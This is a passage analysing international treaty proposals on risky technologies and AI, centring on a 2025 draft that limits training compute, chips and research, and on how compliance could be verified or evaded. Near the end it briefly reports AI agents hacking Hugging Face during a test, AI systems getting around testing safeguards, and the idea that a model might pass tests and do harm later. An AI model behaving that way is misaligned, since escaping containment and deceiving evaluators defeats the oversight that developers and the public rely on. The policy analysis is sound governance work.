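Lerner's most serious objection is that an institution strong enough to enforce its rules everywhere would be hard for voters to control. Its staff would have the usual human faults, and their noble purpose might make them more willing to override people who disagreed. Modern technology could make such an institution stronger still. Lerner warns against overstating the danger, but he counts an unaccountable global tyranny as a possible global catastrophic risk in its own right. He thinks national governments are less likely to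 threaten humanity's future than a global sovereign "emboldened by a crusading faith to save Mankind".

Lerner and Hughes both quote Albert Einstein's 1947 appeal to the United Nations, in which he wrote that there could be no complete agreement on controlling atomic energy without a change in the traditional idea of national sovereignty. Lerner treats the appeal as typical of scientists who regard national borders as arbitrary. Hughes ends his essay by repeating Einstein's call, and writes that "we really have no other choice". He thought regulation had to be global and in place before the first disaster.

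Hughes wanted the new agencies to be under public control. Unions and campaigners would watch the laboratories, and he wanted voters to keep pressure on the agencies so that nobody could weaken or capture them. Wilson's treaty had more formal safeguards. A majority of states could overrule the experts, who would also have to consider public comments before most major decisions.

These replies work better for Wilson than for Hughes. Wilson's regulator would have been far from a global tyrant, because it would have had no army and governments could have reversed its decisions. Even so, people in an outvoted country could not have removed the experts, and many of the voting governments would have been unelected. Hughes, however, wanted agencies that could monitor computer networks and scientific papers and that would have military force behind them.

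Much of Lerner's criticism does not apply to Wilson's regulator, but only because the regulator could not have coerced a major power. A body that could would need the kind of strength Lerner fears. Lerner accepts that leaving a catastrophic threat unaddressed might be even worse than losing accountability. His preference for separate, competing governments has a similar weakness, because each would have the same reasons to regulate too little.

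## Did states adopt any such rules?

States never negotiated a general treaty on emerging technologies, and Wilson's proposal attracted little notice. In early 2013 he and Baum launched a crowdfunding campaign, Preventing Technological Disaster Through International Treaties, to raise $8,000 for a full academic paper extending the research. Baum reported in *New IEET Article On International Treaties For Emerging Technologies* that they had raised only $300 and had instead written their short article on possible hosts for the treaty.

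Scholars did not take the subject much further. Rhodes and Kemp listed the few earlier studies of whether the world's institutions could handle such risks, and Wilson's was the only one they cited on international law. They also found the development of human-level AI "ungoverned" and called it the most neglected area of international AI law. States have since made agreements on AI alone, beginning in 2023.

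Governments considered rules for four other technologies before anyone had shown that the feared harm would happen. These cases are better evidence of what governments would accept than a failed fundraising campaign is.

### Human cloning and heritable changes

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposed a treaty against human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. The three lawyers feared that parents and scientists would move from copying people to improving them, and that the improved people would eventually form a new species. Each species might then try to enslave or exterminate the other. This was an argument about existential risk, although they expressed it in terms of human rights.

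The proposed Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species has six short articles. It would require governments to take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with reproductive cells or embryos that someone had deliberately altered in a heritable way. Governments would also have to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories. States could not exempt themselves from any of the rules when joining. The ban was meant to apply the precautionary principle by requiring supporters of the forbidden practices to make their case before proceeding.

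Enforcement was the least developed part of the draft. It would set up a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Annas and colleagues also wanted a monitoring body to enforce the bans by "announcing and denouncing" suspected violators. They wanted two new international crimes, one for each kind of pregnancy, but doubted that the International Criminal Court would get jurisdiction over them soon.

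The draft's great advantage was that it named a specific act, since a doctor either starts a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or doesn't. Even so, the wording needed care, as several national laws had shown. Some countries had banned the creation of a genetically "identical" human being, but a clone is usually not quite identical because it carries a little DNA from the woman who supplied the egg. British law defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed a new ban two weeks later, and a higher court then decided that the old law had covered them.

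The United Nations was already discussing a treaty. In August 2001 France and Germany had asked for a convention against reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. They wanted a second round of talks to cover heritable genetic changes and research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos only for study. About 80 countries attended the first meeting in February 2002, and almost all supported a treaty. But the United States said it would support one only if it also banned research cloning.

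Governments that opposed cloning babies disagreed about whether a treaty should also ban cloning for research. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, Costa Rica submitted a draft treaty against all human cloning in 2003. Forty-five countries, including the United States, sponsored a resolution supporting such a ban. Fourteen others, including Belgium, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, sponsored a rival resolution that would have let each country set its own rules on research cloning.

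On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Britain, China, France and Germany voted for the delay, probably because they expected the broader ban to win otherwise. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer to agreement in 2004, and they settled for a declaration.

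The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. France and Germany, which had begun the process together, voted on opposite sides. The United States voted in favour, while Britain, China, India and Japan voted against. Seven more delegations later said they had meant to vote in favour, but even 91 supporters would have been less than half of the UN's 191 members.

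The UN declaration against human cloning is not binding, and its main sentence is ambiguous. UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports that the declaration calls on governments to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" such cloning conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that doesn't think research cloning violates human dignity can read this as permission. The British ambassador complained that it might "sow confusion", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*, and Britain continued to license the research.

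The second round of talks, on heritable genetic changes, never took place. The UN declaration on human cloning mentions such changes only indirectly, by asking countries to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium on heritable editing, as *Heritable human genome editing* recounts, but its report was not binding. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children with edited genes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison under domestic law. There is still no worldwide treaty on human cloning or heritable editing.

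### Geoengineering

Governments got further with geoengineering, partly because they could use existing treaties. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis to justify it and the risks have been properly considered. They made an exception for small studies in controlled settings. This rule is close to the strongest form of precaution that Wilson suggested.

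Rhodes and Kemp describe the decision as a possible "de-facto moratorium". The parties repeated it in 2016, adding that more research was needed, but it has never been binding. It also does not cover the United States, which never joined the convention and is one of the countries most capable of large-scale geoengineering.

A second group of governments tried to go beyond soft law. They belong to two linked treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996. Their first concern was ocean fertilisation, adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. According to *Marine geoengineering*, a page from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, they resolved in 2008 that this should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they added a procedure for deciding which projects count as research.

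These resolutions did not stop a private venture from dumping about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada in 2012. The next year the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rule binding. It forbids governments to let anyone place matter in the sea for listed kinds of marine geoengineering, unless the list allows an exception. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, for which only research projects can get a permit. The parties can add other techniques later.

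The amendment is still not in force. Two-thirds of the protocol's parties have to accept it, and Britain became the first to do so in 2016, according to the IMO. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* reports that officials at the meeting were still reminding governments to accept it. The older resolutions apply in the meantime.

The delay has begun to matter. In a statement published by the IMO, the parties noted reports of a growing number of marine geoengineering activities and said that these, including those of private companies, could cause harm. *Global Shipping Regulators Warn of Negative Impacts of Marine Geoengineering* reports that a working group of the parties is trying to clarify how the treaties apply to the newer techniques. Few companies had money at stake in a ban in 2013, but governments that accept the amendment now may have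 to disappoint investors.

### Nanotechnology

Neither Howard's treaties nor the framework convention of Abbott and colleagues led to negotiations. In 2013, Marchant, one of the three lawyers who had proposed the framework in 2006, found in *Nanotechnology Regulation* that at least 60 countries had national nanotechnology programmes. Governments were spending about $10 billion a year on research, and companies about the same. Governments did not want to put that growth at risk. They also hoped nanotechnology would bring better cancer treatments and cleaner energy, so very strict rules might have harmed public health.

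Marchant thought the greatest obstacle was uncertainty about the risks. Some animal studies had found possible hazards, others had found nanomaterials relatively harmless, and scientists had no agreed way of testing them. The single-walled carbon nanotube alone may come in 50,000 varieties with different properties, which a rule for all of nanotechnology would treat alike.

Nobody had a workable legal definition of nanomaterials. Most definitions covered particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across, but there is no obvious reason to regulate a particle of 99 nanometres and not one of 101. Almost every object also contains some particles in that range. In 2011 the European Commission decided that a material counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles fall within the range. A company might avoid such a rule by changing the mix of particle sizes.

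International bodies continued to work on nanomaterials without a treaty. The OECD kept developing safety tests, and in 2013 it recommended that its members regulate manufactured nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws, adapted where necessary. The International Organization for Standardization kept developing standards for terminology and measurement. Both organizations still do this work, but neither the recommendation nor the standards bind governments.

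This was less of a failure than it looks. Marchant compared the United States, the European Union and South Korea and found their policies relatively consistent, although no treaty required it. Under Abbott's prisoner's dilemma, one would expect more undercutting. For ordinary risks such as toxic particles, sharing information may have done much of what the framework convention was meant to do in its early years. It would not have done much about self-copying machines, but nobody has built any, so governments have not faced that risk.

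### Autonomous weapons

In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons began in 2014. They produced an agreed definition only in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries accepted a text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of that year. Support was broad, at least in principle. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

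At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to talks on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on such rules. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's opposition in particular weakened the outcome.

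The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but accepted that people could see it as falling short. The Brazilian ambassador told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

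He had a point, because the weapons were mostly hypothetical when governments took up the subject. By 2026, activists said that armies in a few conflicts had already used drones able to strike on their own, though not widely. If they are right, governments have lost part of the advantage of starting early, since it is easier to give up a weapon that nobody has than one an enemy may be using.

### Where the efforts got stuck

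| | Could states name the forbidden act? | Did major powers want the technology? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Yes | Not cloned babies, but several wanted research cloning | A non-binding declaration |
| Geoengineering | Yes for ocean fertilisation, only loosely for the rest | There was little demand when states made the rules | Non-binding decisions, and a binding amendment not in force |
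| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | Tests, standards and guidance |
| Autonomous weapons | Only after twelve years of talks | Yes | A plan to develop rules by 2028 |

Governments seem to find it easier to prohibit an act they can describe clearly. They wrote prohibitions for cloning and ocean fertilisation, where they could specify what a doctor or a ship's captain must not do, but never did so for nanotechnology. Even so, neither prohibition has become binding worldwide.

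The failure to ban cloning is the most instructive, because hardly any government wanted cloned babies. The treaty failed because one side would not ban reproductive cloning without also banning research cloning. Annas and colleagues describe two reasons for the same demand in the US Congress. Some supporters objected to making human embryos in a laboratory at all, and others thought that once scientists had made cloned embryos, somebody would inevitably implant one. A treaty that banned only reproductive cloning would have done little to satisfy either group.

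This suggests a problem with Wilson's plan to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI in one treaty. Even if governments had agreed on containment for engineered viruses, some might have refused to sign without limits on something else. His majority voting would have made agreement harder still, because each government would have had to worry about subjects that others might add later.

The interests of major powers may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons than the consensus rule. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the opponents included the countries with the most to give up. The consensus rule made it easy for them to block a treaty, but a treaty adopted by majority vote in another forum would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.

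States usually adopted soft law instead of treaties, and it was much quicker. The cloning declaration took three and a half years from the first request, and the resolution on ocean fertilisation needed no ratification. The reasons for accepting soft law varied. Shared tests met a real need in nanotechnology, while the cloning declaration let both sides stop arguing without changing what they did. Many countries have refused to treat soft law as enough for autonomous weapons, which is one reason those talks continue.

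Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially since they are not a random sample and the possible causes overlap. The two technologies that major powers wanted most were also the two that governments found hardest to define. There may be no nanotechnology treaty because the worst dangers never appeared, not because governments would have refused one.

States had some earlier successes. In 1976 they agreed to ban hostile modification of the weather and the wider environment, after the United States had tried to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. American research in the field had declined sharply by 1979, according to Rhodes and Kemp. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet put into wide use. That ban was adopted under the same convention and consensus rule as the talks on autonomous weapons. It fits the pattern, because the banned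 act was specific and armies had other ways to disable an enemy, but it also shows that states can ban a weapon in advance.

The evidence is therefore stronger against Wilson's treaty than against more modest ones. None of the four efforts would have created a body with general authority over companies and laboratories, and governments hesitated to accept even much weaker measures. However, none of the efforts involved a danger that most governments believed might soon kill many of their own people. Wilson and Baum had named an imminent threat as one of the few things that could create the political will for a treaty, and these cases don't show how governments would respond to such a threat.

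## How do later AI treaty proposals differ?

Wilson added AI to a treaty designed mainly for biology laboratories. Later authors eventually wrote proposals for AI alone. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which drew on workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, chose three recommendations from more than 100 ideas. It advised governments to make rules for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, rehearse their response to an engineered pandemic, and pay more attention to existential risk, possibly through a UN office. The report lists AI among the leading risks but does not recommend an AI treaty.

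### Certificates, a single laboratory and a cap

By 2023, chatbots such as ChatGPT had convinced many more people that general AI might be close. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, if their governments' oversight of AI met international standards. Member governments would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rule, which Wilson had left out. The scheme doesn't cover military AI.

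Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further the same year with their proposal for a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits of its work and ban such development everywhere else. Having a single laboratory would end the race among members, but they would have to trust whoever ran it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to accept the arrangement.

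In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. It centred on limiting "compute", the amount of calculation used to build an AI system. *New AI safety treaty paper out* recommends a milder approach, regulating development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

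The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does none of the things described above. Governments must assess the risks AI systems pose to these values and give people remedies. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures.

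The European convention does not cover national defence, exempts activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It requires governments to consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, but does not limit computing or research. A post on the forum LessWrong compares many proposed AI agreements to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica. The comparison also fits the European convention, which may do some good but was not designed to prevent a catastrophe.

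### The 2025 draft

The most detailed later proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Wilson had relied on for much of his account of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles with commentary. A similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

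The draft agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close a given project is to that point, the draft regulates the computation, chips and ideas that go into an AI system.

The limits on calculation apply to training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

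- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training.
- Anyone planning to use more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but less than these limits, must first show the treaty's technical body the code and data. The developer may use only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
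- Smaller training runs need no permission.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the maximum, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum by mid-2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" only above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft would ban training.

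Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose low numerical limits, partly to allow for better algorithms, and they describe the numbers as guesses. Choosing the numbers means deciding how much risk to accept. Once they are set, a company could work out in advance whether a project was legal, which it could not do under Wilson's "reasonable grounds for concern".

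The second set of rules covers the chips. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, processors widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI services.

Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the size limit could break the training rules, but only very slowly. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the forbidden 10<sup>24</sup>. A cluster of 1,000 would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours.

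The third set restricts research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model without exceeding the limits on calculation. The technical body would decide which work on general-purpose AI, efficient training or faster AI chips to monitor and which to prohibit. People could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Howard's Version B had a similar aim for nanotechnology, but the 2025 draft does not restrict most related science, including AI for drug discovery or climate models. The draft accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

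### The "facility" that AI now has

The draft's chip rules are possible because the most capable AI systems turned out to need thousands of specialised chips working together. In 2007, Hughes had thought inspectors would have no AI facility to visit. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Such a site gives off a lot of heat, and its substations and transmission lines show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s.

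The chips are also easier to trace than the DNA synthesisers that Church and Wilson wanted to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The treaty's technical body could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. For older chips, governments would start with sales records. Taiwan would find it hard to join because its status is disputed, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement.

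Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Running a finished model (inference) needs much less communication between chips than training a new one. With the methods of 2025, slow cables between the chips could therefore allow inference while preventing large-scale training. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. Gubrud and Altmann had proposed a similar check for armed drones, in which inspectors would compare a record of an attack with a code stored at the time of the attack.

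*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, another 2025 study, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If one method fails, another may still catch the violation. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested some of this equipment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features that could resist a capable government afraid of being caught are two to five years away. The first inspectors would therefore have to work inside the data centres.

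This improves on the early proposals, but Hughes is still partly right. The inspectors would be looking for the hardware that one method of building AI requires. If another method needed only ordinary computers, they would again have little to inspect.

### What the inspectors could miss

The draft's most serious weakness is its vulnerability to better algorithms. It cites research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, developers would need only 1/81 as much, and a project that would now occupy 16 H100s for two years would take nine days on the same chips. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps eventually home computers, which the authors doubt is feasible and consider morally undesirable.

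The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is much harder to check than the chip rules. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be critical. The United States and China could interview them, follow their employment and put auditors in high-risk organisations. But a few unknown people with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, was worth around two years of normal progress.

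Hidden chips are another problem. Smugglers may have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. According to the proposal, it is unclear whether inspectors could find clusters of about 1,000 chips, and those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. The timetable reflects this difficulty. The draft article gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, though the smallest ones are expected to take up to two years, according to an appendix. Researchers might also find a good way to train models on dispersed chips with slow connections, so the draft restricts research on the subject.

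The third limit is that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for public download. The draft restricts further training of such models, but people could still run them. It justifies this partly on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If developers trained a model that could, the draft warns, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. That would require far more intrusive monitoring and might be impossible. A limit on training therefore achieves less by itself the longer governments wait to adopt such a treaty.

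### The Californian company again

Chip inspections would hardly have affected the hypothetical 2013 company with the self-improving program, which would have needed thousands of that era's ordinary servers to match 16 H100s. The strongest part of the 2025 draft would not have applied to the company either, because it could not have trained anything large enough to require permission.

The research rules would be more dangerous for the company. They cover new ways of building general-purpose AI as well as improvements to present ones, so the technical body could well prohibit the project. Wilson's treaty would have let the company apply for a permit and argue with the experts, whereas under the 2025 draft, staff who continued the work and investors who paid them would be committing an offence. The authorities would first have to learn of the work, most likely from an employee. The draft protects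 such employees from dismissal and prosecution, and other countries would have to offer them asylum.

If the same company instead started in 2026 and rented 1,000 H100s, the chips would be in a declared data centre. To use more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the company would have to submit its code, and an American or Chinese inspector could refuse permission without showing that the program was dangerous. If it went ahead secretly, inspectors would have several chances to notice during the 12 days it needed to reach the forbidden level. The draft is therefore much better suited to stopping the kind of project leading companies run now than the small, clever project many people feared in 2013.

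### Early and late designs compared

| | Howard's ban (2002) | Framework convention (2006) | Wilson's treaty (2013) | Certification of countries (2023) | Draft on superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard named | Misuse of nanotechnology | Harm from nanotechnology, still unknown | Catastrophe from bioengineering, nanotechnology or AI | Harm from civilian AI | Human extinction caused by superintelligence |
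| Thing regulated | The whole field | Very little at first | Projects, laboratories, scientists and publications | Each country's oversight of AI | Training, chips and research |
| Trigger | Any nanotechnology work | New evidence, followed by a protocol | "Reasonable grounds for concern" | Failure to meet international standards | Fixed amounts of computing, and a list of restricted research |
| Verifier | A new organisation and other states | Governments' own reports | International inspectors | A new organisation | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence |
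| Sanction | Referral to the Security Council | None at first | Fines and damages | Loss of certification and trade | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force |
| Non-parties | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | The same loss of trade | No access to AI chips, and the same sanctions and force |

The greatest change is in how the proposals deal with outsiders (last row). The early authors mostly hoped that outsiders would join, whereas the 2025 draft treats an outsider building superintelligence as a threat to every member.

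### Two governments in charge

Wilson would have let a majority of countries outvote the few able to build advanced AI. The 2025 draft would instead give control of the treaty to an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and at first consist only of the United States and China. The two could amend the text for everyone, while other member countries could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by the two countries' lead in AI. This arrangement would make the treaty more attractive to them, but probably less attractive to India or France.

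The consensus rule also weakens inspections of the Council's own members, where they matter most. A country must let inspectors in within 24 hours once the Council calls for a challenge inspection, but the Council must first agree by consensus, and nothing in the text stops a member from voting on its own case. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

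To make up for this, each of the two could use its own intelligence services to check the other. If one became convinced the other was cheating, it could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to destroying chips by military force. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It could not occupy territory or try to change a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The same powers would apply against non-members and countries that had left.

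These powers raise legal difficulties. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies when a country has suffered an armed attack, and training an AI model is not obviously one. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties. Members could agree not to object to a strike on their own data centres, but the treaty could not take away the rights of a country that never signed it.

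The practical difficulty is worse, because Russia has nuclear weapons and would not be on the Council at first, and the two countries that would be on it would be each other's most likely targets. If a threat of force failed to stop a secret project, the members would have to choose between letting the project continue and risking a nuclear war.

Governments won't accept all this soon, so an appendix sketches a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration, shared information and research on verification, and only later reaches binding limits. This is close to the framework approach of Abbott and colleagues, except that the final rules are already written down.

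### Evidence in 2026

In 2013 the case for fearing general AI rested on arguments about machines that nobody had built, but by 2026 there were incidents to investigate. During a test by OpenAI that summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Abbott and colleagues had wanted a scientific committee as part of a nanotechnology treaty, whereas the UN has a scientific panel for AI without a treaty.

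In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal on the website of the President of Finland, national leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Such incidents would probably satisfy Wilson's "reasonable grounds for concern", and they strengthen Druzin and colleagues' argument that governments already have a duty to act.

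The incidents show that an AI system can do serious things its developers did not intend, outside the place where they meant to keep it. They do not establish whether a future system could kill everyone, or how likely that is, so the case for banning training above a certain level still relies on extrapolating from small failures to a very large one.

The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, so testing a finished model can itself be dangerous. Shulman and Armstrong had warned that a machine might instead pass its tests and do harm later. Both dangers are reasons for limits that apply before training, as in the 2025 draft, because such limits don't depend on the finished model behaving well.

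### What governments did next

Lawyers and politicians responded quickly to the AI companies' warnings. In September 2026 Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argued that these warnings made international legal work urgent. Five days later the President of Finland published the national leaders' appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. They called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

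This was an appeal rather than a treaty text. China had already formally proposed an international AI institution in July 2025, the first major power to do so, according to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. The United States was the main obstacle. Aguirre recounts that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for more cooperation and common testing standards.

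On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it includes independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The accord was reached quickly, but as soft law it binds nobody, and it covers companies in only one country.

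Some people wanted to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning. On the same day, American lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a law could restrain companies in the United States but not a laboratory in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

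### Could such a treaty work, and would it be safe?

The history of arms control poses the most direct challenge to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that rivals have agreed to limit strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal, or when the weaker one decided it could not win. China produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and American companies are perhaps six to twelve months ahead. Some American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will then accept worse terms.

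Earlier agreements mostly fit this pattern. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this but gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. A treaty that fixed an American lead in AI might last no longer. The 2025 draft avoids this problem by holding both countries to the same training limits and giving each a veto. The draft acknowledges that the United States would be giving up its lead.

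Supporters of later AI treaties answer sceptics that superintelligence, unlike a battleship, could kill the people who built it. That would largely remove the prisoner's dilemma, but only if both governments believed it. Mahmood reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, but none wanted to slow down alone. China's top spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. Fear of losing political control might lead China to negotiate or to build its own systems faster.

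*Treaty-Following AI* points out that even governments negotiating in good faith after a crisis would have to accept intrusive monitoring of their AI activities, and that any agreement would need continuing enforcement. A law review article, *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), asks whether international law is the right tool for AI at all.

Compute thresholds are also disputed. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the thresholds governments were then using shortsighted and likely to fail, because the link between computing and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Scher and colleagues agree that the measure is imperfect. They would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. This would help if someone noticed in time that the link had changed,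 but not if a company reached a dangerous level in a way nobody had thought to measure.

Other critics fear that an effective treaty could help an authoritarian government, because it would track chips, watch researchers and approve their projects. Lerner had a similar fear about global institutions in general. The draft accepts this danger but considers the alternative worse. It argues that without a treaty, a private company may build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might then control it. To protect against abuse, it suggests narrow powers, shared control and openness. This reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely, because others would see the surveillance as a certain harm and the danger it is meant to prevent as imaginary.

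Some people who share the fears of Scher and colleagues might find their draft too lenient, because it leaves the chips in place. A country that broke the agreement openly could start a large training run within days. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, that country might need ten years or more to rebuild them, giving others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on inspection and the threat of force. They also mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. Neither military seems likely to agree to that, particularly if its own systems ran on the same chips.

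Governments could also act without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm and bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. A large market such as the European Union could do this without American or Chinese consent. Companies that wanted to sell there would have a reason to comply, but a government building an AI for its own army would not.
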